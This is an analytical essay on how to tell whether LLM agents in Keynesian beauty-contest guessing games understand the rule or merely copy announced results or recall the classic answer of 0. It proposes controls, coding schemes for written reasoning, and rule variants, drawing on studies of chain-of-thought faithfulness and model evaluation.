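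The proof assumes that the game goes on forever, that there are finitely many possible choices, that all players see everybody's choices, and that no agent's beliefs rule out something that can happen. But in the AgentScope experiment, agents could choose any real number, were told only the winning number, and played only a few rounds. The theorem also covers only what happens eventually, so it does not predict how close agents should be to equilibrium after five or ten rounds. Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small reasoning model, in five repeated games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to a game about marketing promotions, and reports that the simulations confirmed the theory's predictions.

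The theorem shows that agents that reason in a certain way will converge, which is useful to anyone who wants agents to reach equilibrium. But to infer understanding from convergence, Pan and colleagues need the converse, that agents that converge have reasoned. That is false, because a group of copiers can converge without reasoning.

### Controls that separate copying from reasoning

#### Withholding the results

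The most direct control is to announce nothing between rounds. A copier then has nothing to copy, while an agent that understands the rule can continue without help. Tembine and colleagues point out that a player who knows the rule needs only a starting point, since each further step follows from the one before. The prompt should still include the agent's own earlier reports and state that a new round is beginning, because otherwise each round just repeats the first.

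Experiments with people show how much the results matter. In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007), pairs of students played ten rounds of the two-player classic game, in which 0 never loses. About 10% of those who began with this game chose 0 in the first round, and the table gives the share who chose it in the tenth.

| What the students learned after each round | Share choosing 0 in round 10 |
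|---|---|
| The other player's number, the target and their own winnings | 73.5% |
| Only their own winnings | 26.1% |
| Nothing | 25.0% |

When students saw no results, their numbers showed no significant downward trend. When they saw full results, the median reached 0, but only after about seven rounds. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that the students reached 0 by adapting to what they saw, not by working out the solution. One student, whose opponent had kept winning with 0, chose 0 in the last round to see whether it would win for them too.

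Larger groups may be different. Weber (2003), in *'Learning' with no feedback in a competitive guessing game*, found that people's numbers fell over the rounds even though they were told nothing about the results. Simply playing again seems to have led some of them to think further. If LLM agents moved from 30 to 20 and then to 10 without seeing any results, that would be much better evidence of reasoning than the same movement with a winning number announced each round.

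#### Announcing the winner's report

A less drastic option, which requires only a small change to the prompt, is to announce the winning report instead of the target. Suppose the reports in the first round average 50 and the one closest to the target of 30 is 31. Agents that copy the announced number will all report 31 in the second round. They all tie, so the announced number is 31 again and the group stays there. Agents that apply the rule will keep moving towards 10. The same kind of copying probably kept Lu's PaLM agents at 50.

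#### Playing against programs

Programs can take the place of the other agents, but they have to change their numbers in a way that the agent can foresee. If they always report 64, for example, an agent can be right in every round after the first by copying the previous target of about 37, so those rounds don't show whether it understands the rule. The programs could instead alternate between 20 and 60, which makes the target alternate between about 15 and 35. An agent that copies the previous target is then wrong in every round, while one that has noticed the pattern and understands the rule is right.

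Programs that copy the last winning number are even more useful. If that number was 30, they will all report 30, and the new target will be about 20. A single LLM agent among them can copy and report 30, apply the rule to what the others will do and report 20, or report the equilibrium of 10. These responses are easy to tell apart. The best answer is 20, so the test rewards an agent for predicting its opponents as well as for understanding the rule.

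#### Changing the constant midway

Once a group has settled at 10, the experimenter can raise the constant from 5 to 20, which moves the equilibrium to 20 / (1/2) = 40. Copiers report 10 in the next round because that was the last winning number, so the new winning number is 10/2 + 20 = 25. If they keep copying, the next two winning numbers are 32.5 and 36.25. The gap to 40 halves each round, just as the gap to 10 did before.

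An agent that reasons can go straight to 40. It might also report 25, if it expects the others to copy and wants to beat them. The first report after the change is therefore the one to look at:

| First report after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 10 | The agent copied the last winning number and ignored the new constant |
| 25 | It applied the new rule once, to an expected average of 10 |
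| 32.5 | It applied the new rule twice |
| 40 | It found the new equilibrium |
| Below 10 | It continued the earlier downward trend or recited the classic answer |

The change also widens the gap between the equilibrium and the results of the other simple rules. Agents that report two-thirds of the last winning number now settle at a winning number of 30, which is 10 below the equilibrium. Before the change, they settled 2.5 below it.

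The result is easier to interpret alongside a comparison group of new agents who play under the rule 20 + 1/2 × average without any history. If they often report 40 while the experienced agents report 10, the model can solve the game, but seeing earlier results has led it to copy them.

In the other, the experimenter announces a new part of the experiment but keeps the same rule. Grosskopf and Nagel found that students who moved from the two-player game to a larger group raised their numbers, which looked sensible because 0 is no longer a safe choice there. But students who moved in the opposite direction also raised theirs, although a higher number can only hurt a player in the two-player game. Much of the increase was apparently a reaction to starting something new. If LLM agents also raise their numbers after the announcement alone, a report of 25 after a real rule change is weaker evidence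 that they have read the new rule.

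## Reading the agents' written reasoning for errors

Different methods often lead to the same number, so it helps to read how the agent reached it. In their discussion of changed rules, Pan and colleagues print three written answers. They present 10 as a success and 0 and 51 as typical mistakes. The 10 and the 0 come from the game with the target 5 + 1/2 × average, and the 51 comes from a game with the target 51/100 × average, where the equilibrium is still 0. All three written answers contain errors, including the successful one, and the labels on the two mistakes don't describe them well.

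### The answer of 10

The agent assumes that random reports would average 50 and takes six steps from there: 30, 20, 15, 12.5, 11.25 and 10.625. It looks for the point where further reasoning no longer changes the choice, which it correctly calls the Nash equilibrium.

The agent's reasoning is right up to this point. It then writes that the numbers stabilise in the "mid- to low-single digits", although the numbers in its own list approach 10 and can never fall below it. The agent still reports 10, calling it an educated guess because it can't know how many steps the others will take.

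Pan and colleagues label this answer as a correct calculation of the equilibrium, but the text doesn't show that the agent knew why 10 is correct. The agent never writes x = 5 + x/2 or checks that 10 leads back to 5 + 5 = 10. It may have rounded 10.625, or it may have believed that the equilibrium was about 4 and gone higher because it expected the others to stop early.

### The answer of 0

This agent also begins well. The table paraphrases its answer line by line.

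| What the agent wrote | Check |
|---|---|
| The target is 5 + 1/2 × average | Correct |
| Random reports average 50, so the target is 30 | Correct |
| If everybody reports 30, the target is 20, then 15, and so on | Correct |
| The numbers fall until they reach a stable point | Correct when starting from 50 |
| If the target is a fraction of the average, the stable point is usually the lower boundary, here 0 | True of the classic game, but this target also has a constant |
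| The formula can only reduce a number | False below 10, since it turns 4 into 7 |
| In theory, everybody should report 0 | False |
| Real players may not get that far, so a number just above 0 might be smart | Relies on the false equilibrium |
| The agent's official number is 0 | Matches the supposed equilibrium, but not the line before |

The agent would have caught the mistake by reapplying the formula it had written down at the start. If everybody reports 0, the average is 0 and the target is 5 + 0 = 5, so a player who switches to 5 wins alone.

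The agent concluded that everybody should report 0, and it reported 0. Pan and colleagues describe this decision as inconsistent with the agent's considerations, but the contradiction comes earlier, between the numbers it calculated and its general claim about games of this type. Its calculation stopped at 15, so it didn't ignore an equilibrium it had worked out.

Recall explains the answer better. The agent recognised the kind of game and took its conclusion from the classic version. This fits Teo's conclusion that agents respond to a game's general category but not to its local structure. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in board games, where models give plausible answers that may suit games from their training data but not the position on the board.

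### The answer of 51

In the game with the target 51/100 × average, the agent again assumes random reports that average about 50. It then writes that 51/100 of this average is about 51, instead of 25.5. Next it supposes that everybody reports 51 and writes that 51/100 of 51 is still 51, instead of 26.01. It even notes that the multiplier is slightly more than half, which is enough to show that both results are about double the correct values. It concludes that 51 is the best choice and reports it.

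Pan and colleagues classify this as a calculation error, which they describe as a simple slip, such as a wrong average, within otherwise correct reasoning. But the averages here are right, and the agent got 51 from two different ones. A slip in the multiplication would probably not give the same result twice. The agent seems to have treated "51/100" as a position on the scale from 0 to 100 instead of as a multiplier. An experimenter could test this by asking the same model, in a separate prompt, for 51/100 of 50. If it answers 25.5, its arithmetic is fine and it misread the rule.

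### A coding scheme for a second reader

Other readers might classify these three answers differently, so a researcher needs written definitions that two people can apply independently. Six codes cover the main cases.

| Code | Sign in the text | What it implies about understanding | Would a calculator fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread rule | The agent uses a different target from the one in the prompt | It does not understand this rule, but might solve the game if it read the rule correctly | No, it would calculate the wrong thing |
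| Arithmetic slip | The operation is right but the result is wrong | Very little, since the method may be sound | Yes |
| Iteration stopped early | The steps are correct but end before the equilibrium, without a reason | It can apply the rule but has not found where it leads | Partly, since further steps become easier |
| Recalled answer | The agent takes the equilibrium from the classic game or from "games like this" | It knows the classic game but not what the new rule changes | No, unless the agent uses it to check the answer |
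| Choice contradicts reasoning | The text supports one number and the agent reports another, without a reason | It may understand the game but fail to act on it | No |
| Deliberate departure | The agent chooses another number because it expects others to miss the equilibrium | It may understand the game fully | There may be nothing to fix |

An answer can have more than one code, but the reader should mark which error determined the reported number. The answer of 0 is coded as a recalled answer, and 51 as a misread rule. The answer of 10 is mainly an iteration that stopped early, but it may also be a choice that contradicts the reasoning, since the reasoning implies a single-digit answer.

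Other answers that Pan and colleagues print help distinguish errors from deliberate choices. In the classic game, an agent playing a ten-year-old calculates two-thirds of 50 as 32 because it rounds a third of 50 down to 16. This is an arithmetic error, though it may be a deliberate part of the role. An agent playing a professor of game theory stops after three steps and reports 15. It explains that many others will probably stop after two, so it chose to depart from the equilibrium rather than failing to finish the iteration. That choice is sensible if 15 is a good response to what the agent expects the others to do.

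A procedure for the readers already exists for human players. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, had 72 students play in teams of two. Before the final choice, each student sent their partner a suggested number and a message arguing for it. Two research assistants then classified the messages in two stages:

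1. They read only the messages, without the suggested numbers. For each message they recorded the smallest number of reasoning steps consistent with it, and what the student assumed about players who don't think strategically.
2. They then saw the numbers as well, and recorded the largest number of steps consistent with both. They also noted whether the student had identified the equilibrium or used iterated elimination.

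The assistants worked independently in each stage, met to settle disagreements, and could leave a field blank. In the classic game, only 35 of the 72 students revealed a usable starting assumption, and only three identified the equilibrium. LLM agents usually write much more, but the students had a reason to explain themselves honestly, because a convincing message was their only way to influence their partner.

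A program should first remove the reported number from the LLM agent's text. A reader then writes down which number the reasoning supports before seeing the one the agent reported. Otherwise, a reader who sees a 10 at the end may overlook mistakes in the reasoning. Without its 10, the successful answer would seem to support a number well below 10.

A language model can do much of this reading. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the beliefs that four other models stated in their reasoning, without seeing the description of the opponent or the submitted choice. A program then checked whether each choice was a best response to the stated belief. When the prompt described how far the opponent reasoned, choices and stated beliefs agreed closely, and errors came from taking the wrong number of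 steps rather than from miscalculating a best response. The four models were from 2026 and included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, so arithmetic slips are probably less of a problem now than they were for the AgentScope agents.

The results depend on who or what reads the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) measures how often models admit in their reasoning that a hint influenced them, and the rate was 69.7% by one automatic method and 82.6% by another. Researchers should therefore publish how often their two readers agreed before settling their differences, and have people check a sample of any coding done by a model.

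### Are the mistakes infrequent and harmless?

Pan and colleagues say mistakes are infrequent but publish no count. When the multiplier was 51/100, more agents reported numbers around 50, so the kind of mistake made by the agent that reported 51 may even have been common.

Their other claim is that the mistakes don't affect the conclusions about the group. This depends partly on whether the mistakes cancel out. Under the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, recalling the classic answer pulls the average down, while stopping early from a start of 50 pulls it up. Misreading the rule can do either, and arithmetic slips probably go both ways. Suppose a share r of the agents reports 0, a share m reports 50, and the rest report 10:

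average = 10 − 10r + 40m
target = 5 + average/2 = 10 − 5r + 20m

A group average close to 10 is poor evidence that mistakes are rare, because each report of 50 offsets four reports of 0. If 8% of agents report 0, 2% report 50 and the rest report 10, the average and the target are both exactly 10, although one agent in ten is wrong. If the same 8% report 0 and everyone else reports 10, the target is 9.6.

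Averaging over a larger group reduces only the effect of random errors. Suppose 10% of 1,000 agents make a slip that raises or lowers their report by 10 with equal probability. The slips largely cancel, and the average typically changes by about 0.1. If the same 10% recall 0 and report it instead of 10, the average falls by 1, however many agents take part.

Mistakes in a few per cent of answers would hardly change the finding that the group moved towards 10. But Pan and colleagues also conclude that the agents understand the game, and mistakes bear on that conclusion even if they cancel out. A proper count would need a random sample of first-round answers, perhaps 200 per model, including answers that reported 10, since a right number can follow from faulty reasoning. If readers found recall in 6 of the 200, the true share would probably be between about 1% and 6%.

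### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

The coding scheme relies on the text showing how the agent chose its number, which it doesn't always do. One MistralAI-8×22B agent in the classic game names the game and states that the equilibrium strategy is 0 before giving any argument. The "step by step" explanation that follows is muddled. The agent argues that the number to aim for is slightly lower than two-thirds of the average, although the rules set the target at exactly two-thirds, and concludes that 0 is best.

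A model can also settle on an answer before it writes one down. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They also interrupted the models and forced them to answer early. Another model read the partial reasoning and judged whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

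On MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the internal answer and the text developed more or less together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the two improved, with 0 meaning the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS had a smaller gap between the two sets, scoring 0.435 and 0.227.

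If this carries over to guessing games, written reasoning is least trustworthy in the classic game, where a model can recall the answer, and more trustworthy under an unfamiliar rule. Some evidence from AgentScope also suggests that writing out the reasoning affects the number an agent reports. Its Qwen2-72B agents reported much lower numbers in the classic game when the prompt told them to think step by step.

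That doesn't mean every step matters. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often switch from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. When they changed the decision by altering the model's activations, the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

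Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, measured how many of a model's written steps affect its final answer. The models followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each intermediate result. At one of these results, the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a run where that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to one they could predict. This happened for 76.9% of the steps in Qwen3-4B, compared with 11.3% when they made the replacement at a random position. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems. The usual test, which edits the written step and lets the model continue, gave a higher figure for Qwen3-4B, 88.2%.

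#### Testing a single sentence

A reader can't reliably tell from the text alone which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models continue their reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the reasoning included two similar-looking sentences about a possible error. One had no effect on the final answer, while the other raised the chance of reaching it from about 52% to 94%. Capable models identified the important steps from the text better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible.

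When models without a reasoning mode got a problem wrong, the step that mattered was most often the one stating the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that these models often invent a wrong answer at the end rather than reasoning their way to it. The answer of 0 looks similar, because it follows three correct calculations and then a sudden claim about the lower boundary.

The same method could test this by having the model continue the answer 50 times from just after the 15, and 50 times from just after the claim that such games end at the lower boundary. If 10 of the first set and 45 of the second reported 0, the claim would have raised the chance of that answer from 20% to 90%. If nearly all of the first set reported 0, the model was already likely to give that answer before making the claim, despite its calculations. A third set, started before the first calculation, would show whether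 the calculations had any effect.

#### Which text to read

Recent reasoning models produce two texts, a long passage of thinking and a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 87.5% of the thinking passages acknowledged a hint in the prompt, but only 28.6% of the answers did. These figures come from keyword searches, so they are approximate. An agent might mention the classic game in its thinking but not in its answer, so readers should code the thinking when it is available.

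*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. Similarly, an agent that remembers the classic game without naming it may still have calculated its answer from the new rule.

### Defining a concept and applying it

The agent that reported 0 described an equilibrium as a stable point where further steps change nothing, which is a good description for this game, but it then chose a number that isn't one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied models that define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. They argue that a good definition is strong evidence of understanding in people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A model may misunderstand them in other ways, so a good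 definition is weaker evidence that it understands.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts, nine of them from game theory, including best response, iterated dominance and Nash equilibrium. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at creating an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether an example was valid, compared with 50% for guessing.

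The failure rate for creating examples of game theory concepts ranged from 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL, a relative of the Qwen2 models in AgentScope. GPT-4o failed 78% of the time. These rates are rough because each model created only one example per concept. The tasks also added conditions, such as requiring every number in a payoff table to be different, so a model could understand the concept and still fail.

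Mancoridis and colleagues also had models create examples and then judge them in a separate prompt. They scored inconsistency on a scale where 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance. In game theory, GPT-4o scored 0.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.02, so this kind of inconsistency was already rare in some models by 2025.

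#### Knowing what to do and not doing it

A model can also calculate the right choice and then make a different one, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 27B play 64 games, pressing buttons with unknown rewards 50 times in each. The model wrote out a standard method for choosing between new buttons and those that had already given high rewards, calculated a value for each button, and then pressed one. Its calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the button it had calculated to be right only 21% of the time.

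In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed the models' internal states and usually recovered more accurate information about opponents and hidden cards than the models gave when asked. Acting optimally on that information would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games. In the repeated two-player games, the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so the result applies more to direct prompts than to step-by-step ones.

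Reasoning seems to narrow the gap between what models recognise and what they do. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models use an external tool when they recognise that they need one. The standard version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 42.58 percentage points. In the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points.

*Agentic Large Language Models* recommends another remedy, letting the model write a program and having a computer run it. This would help an agent that sets up 5 + x/2 correctly but makes mistakes with the decimals. It wouldn't have helped the agent that reported 0, whose calculations were all correct, unless the agent had also used the program to test its answer.

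To test whether that agent's model lacked the concept or just failed to use it, an experimenter can borrow the separate prompt from Mancoridis and colleagues. The experimenter would give the model the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, state that everybody reports 0, and ask whether any player could do better by changing their number. If the model answers "yes, by reporting 5", it can check an equilibrium but didn't do so during the game. If it answers "no", it can't apply the definition even when asked to.

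## Changing the rule to tell understanding from recall

An agent that works out its answer from the rule and one that repeats a familiar answer can give the same number in one game, but they are unlikely to agree across several related games. This suggests a working definition of understanding as the extent to which an agent's answers follow the rule when it changes and stay the same when only the wording changes.

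The test needs to include both changes to the rule and changes to the wording alone. An agent that always reports 0 passes every test of wording because its answer never changes. An agent that reacts to any change in the prompt may seem to follow the rule if the experimenter tries only two versions.

The definition also allows for partial understanding, which Nagel's students showed. Huang and colleagues quote the students' average first answers as 27.05 for a multiplier of 1/2, 36.73 for 2/3 and 60.12 for 4/3. These averages are far from the equilibria of 0, 0 and 100, but they changed with the rule in roughly the same way as the answers given by one step of reasoning from 50, which are 25, 33.3 and 66.7.

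### An odd fraction and a hint

Pan and colleagues expected agents that understood the game to play almost the same way under the rules 1/2 × average and 51/100 × average, which both have their equilibrium at 0. Applying the rule twice to 50 gives 12.5 with 1/2 and 13.0 with 51/100.

In a third run, the researchers kept 51/100 and added a note to the prompt telling the agents they were playing a variation of the famous two-thirds game. The table also gives the average report, calculated from the winning number.

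| Target | Note | Winning number | Average report | Two steps from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 × average | No | 6.21 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 51/100 × average | No | 11.85 | 23.2 | 13.0 |
| 51/100 × average | Yes | 6.46 | 12.7 | 13.0 |

When the multiplier rose by 0.01, the average report almost doubled, which is a clear failure under the working definition. Reports around 50 were more common with 51/100 and could explain the whole difference. If 28% of the agents reported 50 and the others averaged 12.7, the overall average would be about 23.

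The note removed nearly all of the difference. Pan and colleagues say that this highlights the influence of the models' prior knowledge, and that such a note helps agents understand the setting. These are separate explanations. The note may have reminded agents that the answer to the famous game is 0, or it may have helped them see that 51/100 was a multiplier. The agent that reported 51 seems to have mistaken the fraction for a position on the scale.

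The average with the note is close to the average for a multiplier of 1/2 without it. This fits the second explanation slightly better, since clearing up a misreading should bring the agents back to their usual play. Reminding them of the answer would have had that effect only if the right share of them switched to 0, about 45% if high and low reporters were equally likely to switch. However, some agents may also have recalled the answer when the multiplier was 1/2, and the note may just have restored the same mixture of recall and reasoning.

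The note could have worked in two other ways. It may have reminded agents of the usual method, which is to start at 50 and multiply repeatedly, without giving them the answer. Or it may have suggested that the other players knew the game too, so that lower numbers seemed more likely to win. All four effects lower the winning number when the equilibrium is 0, so the winning number doesn't show which ones occurred.

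A rule with a non-zero equilibrium would separate understanding from recall. A good one is 5 + 51/100 × average, which keeps the unusual fraction but has its equilibrium at 5/0.49 ≈ 10.2.

| What the note might do | Expected change under 5 + 51/100 × average |
|---|---|
| Remind agents of the answer 0 | More reports of 0, which is now wrong |
| Remind agents of the method | More reports of 20.6 and 15.5, the second and third steps from 50 |
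| Help agents read the fraction | Fewer reports near 50 and more at 30.5 or below |
| Suggest that the others know the game | Lower reports, but none below 5 |

A hint that helps in one game could therefore hurt in the other. If the note moved agents closer to 0 under 51/100 × average but away from 10.2 under the new rule, it would mainly be helping them recall an answer. If it moved them closer to the equilibrium in both games, it would be helping them reason or read the rule. Pan and colleagues did not add the note to their game with an equilibrium of 10, so their results don't show which effect it has.

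The experimenter would have to count how many agents report each number, because the average could fall by the same amount in either case. Suppose that without the note 20% of agents report 50 and the rest report 20, for an average of 26. If the note leads all the agents who would have reported 50 to report 20 instead, the average falls to 20. If it instead leads 23% of each group to switch to 0, the average also falls to about 20.

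A simpler check leaves out the famous game. The prompt could give the multiplier as 0.51, or add that 51/100 of 80 is 40.8. If either change alone brought the winning number down to about 6.5, the agents' difficulty would have been with the fraction.

### Multipliers above 1

Researchers can't detect an agent that recites 0 by using multipliers below 1, because the numbers still fall toward 0. A multiplier above 1 makes them rise instead. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds in GAMA-Bench because the models' training data probably contained the standard versions of the games.

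Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents averaged 34.59 with a multiplier of 1/2, 34.59 with 2/3 and 74.92 with 4/3. The researchers conclude that the model played more like people than like the equilibrium. But the human averages come from a first round, while the GPT-3.5 averages appear to cover all 20 rounds, since the model's score of 65.4 in the classic game includes every round and matches 100 minus its average. In the first round, the agents chose about 50, well above the students' average.

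The identical averages for 1/2 and 2/3 are also suspicious. Either the agents ignored the multiplier or one of the figures is a copying error. In both games the agents were slow to react to the results. If they had started at 50 and then copied the last winning number, they would have averaged about 5 with a multiplier of 1/2 and 7.5 with 2/3. The published version of the study, *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), concludes that GPT-3.5 mainly reacted to the previous round and did not work out the best strategy.

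GPT-4o played with 13 multipliers. The table gives its scores for 12 of them, on a scale where 100 is best.

| Multiplier below 1 | Score | Multiplier above 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3 | 7/6 | 55.4 |
| 1/6 | 98.0 | 4/3 | 46.2 |
| 1/3 | 96.6 | 3/2 | 72.8 |
| 1/2 | 95.0 | 5/3 | 69.1 |
| 2/3 | 94.9 | 11/6 | 76.8 |
| 5/6 | 88.8 | 2 | 75.0 |

The average score is 95.4 for multipliers below 1 and a much worse 65.9 for multipliers above 1. Only the scores for multipliers above 1 can show whether an agent understands the game or has memorised the answer 0. With a multiplier of exactly 1, GPT-4o scored 22.7, but this score is hard to interpret because any number is an equilibrium if everybody reports it.

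Larger multipliers don't make the game harder in principle. With a multiplier of 4/3, the first two steps from 50 give 66.7 and 88.9. The third would give 118.5, so the best permitted guess is 100, which is the equilibrium. In the classic game, no finite number of steps from 50 reaches the equilibrium of 0.

A good score in the classic game didn't guarantee a good score with other multipliers. GPT-4o scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B's 82.2 with the standard multiplier, but over the different multipliers it averaged 76.2 (standard deviation 23.4), while Llama-3.1-70B averaged 88.0 (standard deviation 6.2). Testing only the classic game would have made GPT-4o look like the model that understood it better.

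GPT-4o did well on the other half of the definition. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the instructions for the classic game four times, and GPT-4o's scores across the five wordings ranged from 91.6 to 94.9. Its scores in five runs with identical wording ranged from 93.4 to 94.9, so the wording made little difference. But an agent that recites 0 from memory would be just as steady, and the drop above 1 makes recall harder to rule out.

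#### The 4/3 game with other models

In Kader and Lee's one-shot games, every model except o1-preview showed the same weakness, with an estimate of zero steps when the multiplier was 4/3. They suggest the cause is training on games in which the numbers fall. If so, the models recalled a direction or a method, not necessarily the number 0. The estimates can't distinguish these possibilities, because zero steps means only that the answers did not follow the rising series. That could happen if agents picked 50 without thinking or multiplied in the wrong direction. Counting the answers near 0, 37.5 and 50 would help, since an agent that divides 50 by 4/3 gets 37.5.

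Over ten rounds with feedback, all six models raised their guesses, and all except Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to 100. They seem to have done so faster than people in an earlier experiment. However, agents that start at 50 and copy each announced target also climb to 66.7, then 88.9, then 100.

The game also has a small flaw as a test of recall. In groups of three or more, 0 is also an equilibrium, although Kader and Lee call 100 the only one. Suppose everybody reports 0 and one of n players switches to d. The average becomes d/n and the target becomes 4d/(3n). The others are 4d/(3n) away from the target, and the player who switched is d − 4d/(3n) away. The second distance is larger whenever n is at least 3, so nobody gains by leaving 0.

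This second equilibrium is unstable. If the average rises from 0 to 1, the next target is 1.33, then 1.78, and best responses eventually raise everyone's guesses to 100. Reporting 0 in the first round makes sense only if an agent expects nearly everyone else to report 0 too. Still, an agent that recites 0 could claim to have found an equilibrium.

Adding a constant removes this defence. Under the rule 5 + 4/3 × average, the target is 5 when everybody reports 0, so a player who switches to about 5 wins alone. The target is above the average at every number in the range, so 100 is the only equilibrium.

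### Changing only the story

To test the second half of the definition, researchers can keep the rule the same and change how the prompt presents it. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) did this in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* for seven games from experimental economics, with 40 alternative descriptions of each. They divide a prompt into features that affect the payoffs and features that don't, such as names and stories. If each decision problem has one best way to behave, a model that always behaves that way must ignore the features that don't affect the payoffs. So if a model behaves differently under two equivalent descriptions, its behavior was not the best under at least one of them.

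In their guessing game, players choose a whole number from 0 to a maximum between 10 and 50, and the multiplier lies between 0.3 and 1.8. The basic prompt introduces a standard beauty-contest experiment. One alternative presents the numbers as forecasts of confidence in the stock market, and another as the percentage of early viewers who will give a new show five stars. Both alternatives then give the same rule as the basic prompt, that the player closest to the multiplier times the average wins.

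Dong and colleagues compared fitted formulas rather than just average answers. They fitted one formula, which predicts a model's choice from the numbers in the rules, to the model's answers to some of the descriptions. They fitted a second formula to its answers to a description they had held back, then measured how differently the two formulas described new answers to that description. Their measure, total variation distance, is 0 if there is no difference and 1 if there is no overlap.

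The average distance was about 0.20 for the guessing game, compared with 0.05 for a choice between two lotteries and 0.53 for games about giving money to a stranger or trusting a partner, where a story can easily change what seems fair. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the distance by 80% in games with an explicit payoff table but by only 5% in the guessing game. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the steadiest in the guessing game, with a distance of 0.13. The next steadiest of the five models had a distance of 0.16.

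These distances probably make the models look less stable than they were. Two formulas fitted to different samples never agree exactly, so there would be some distance even if the model ignored the story. Over all seven games, using a formula fitted to other descriptions increased the typical prediction error by only about 3% without step-by-step reasoning and 1% with it. Dong and colleagues prefer the total variation distance because it limits how far any bounded measure of performance could differ, but that limit is a worst case.

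A more basic objection is that the best number in the guessing game depends on what the other players will do, and a story can reasonably change an agent's expectations about them. People who forecast the stock market may seem more likely to reason several steps ahead than people who rate television shows, so an agent that reports a lower number in the stock market story could be responding sensibly. A stricter test would describe the opponents identically in every version, or use two players, since one number is then best whatever the opponent does.

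The study measures whether an agent's answers are stable, not whether they are correct. An agent that always reported 0 would look perfectly stable, even with a multiplier of 1.8. But the data could be used to test both halves of the definition, because the multiplier varied from well below 1 to well above it within each story. One could check whether each model's answers jump towards the maximum when the multiplier passes 1, and whether they do so in every story.

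The basic description also names the game, while the alternatives printed in the study don't. Comparing the descriptions under a rule whose equilibrium is not 0 would be another way to test what Pan and colleagues' note did. If reports of 0 were common only when the prompt named the beauty contest, the name would be triggering recall.

The models in all these studies date from May 2025 or earlier. The results show which kinds of failure to look for, but models available in late 2026 may no longer fail in these ways.

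### Five variants and what they separate

"Recall" can mean more than reciting the number 0. A model may have learned that the answer is the lowest permitted number, as in the classic game. Or it may have learned the general formula c/(1 − p) and apply it without checking whether the result makes sense. The table shows the answer each habit would produce in five games, alongside the answer from solving the game. The range is 0 to 100 in all but the last game.

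| Rule | Solving the game | Reciting 0 | Lowest permitted number | Formula without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/100 × average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 + 1/2 × average | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 − 2/3 × average | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 4/3 × average | 100 (0 is unstable) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 × average, range 30 to 100 | 30 | 0 (not allowed) | 30 | 0 (not allowed) |

In the last game, as in the classic one, three steps of elimination lower the limit to 29.6. This is below the lowest number allowed, so everybody should report 30. The target is then 20, which nobody may report, and all players tie. A player who reported a higher number would only be further from the target.

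Testing an agent on both the classic game and a version with the target 51/100 × average can't show which of the four methods it is using, because all four give 0 in both games. The test can reveal that an agent has trouble with the fraction.

Comparing the classic game with one whose target is 5 + 1/2 × average can distinguish agents that solve the game from those that recite 0 or choose the lowest number. Neither this rule nor 100 − 2/3 × average can distinguish solving the game from using the formula. More rules of this kind, with other constants and multipliers, would give more chances to catch arithmetic errors but still wouldn't make that distinction.

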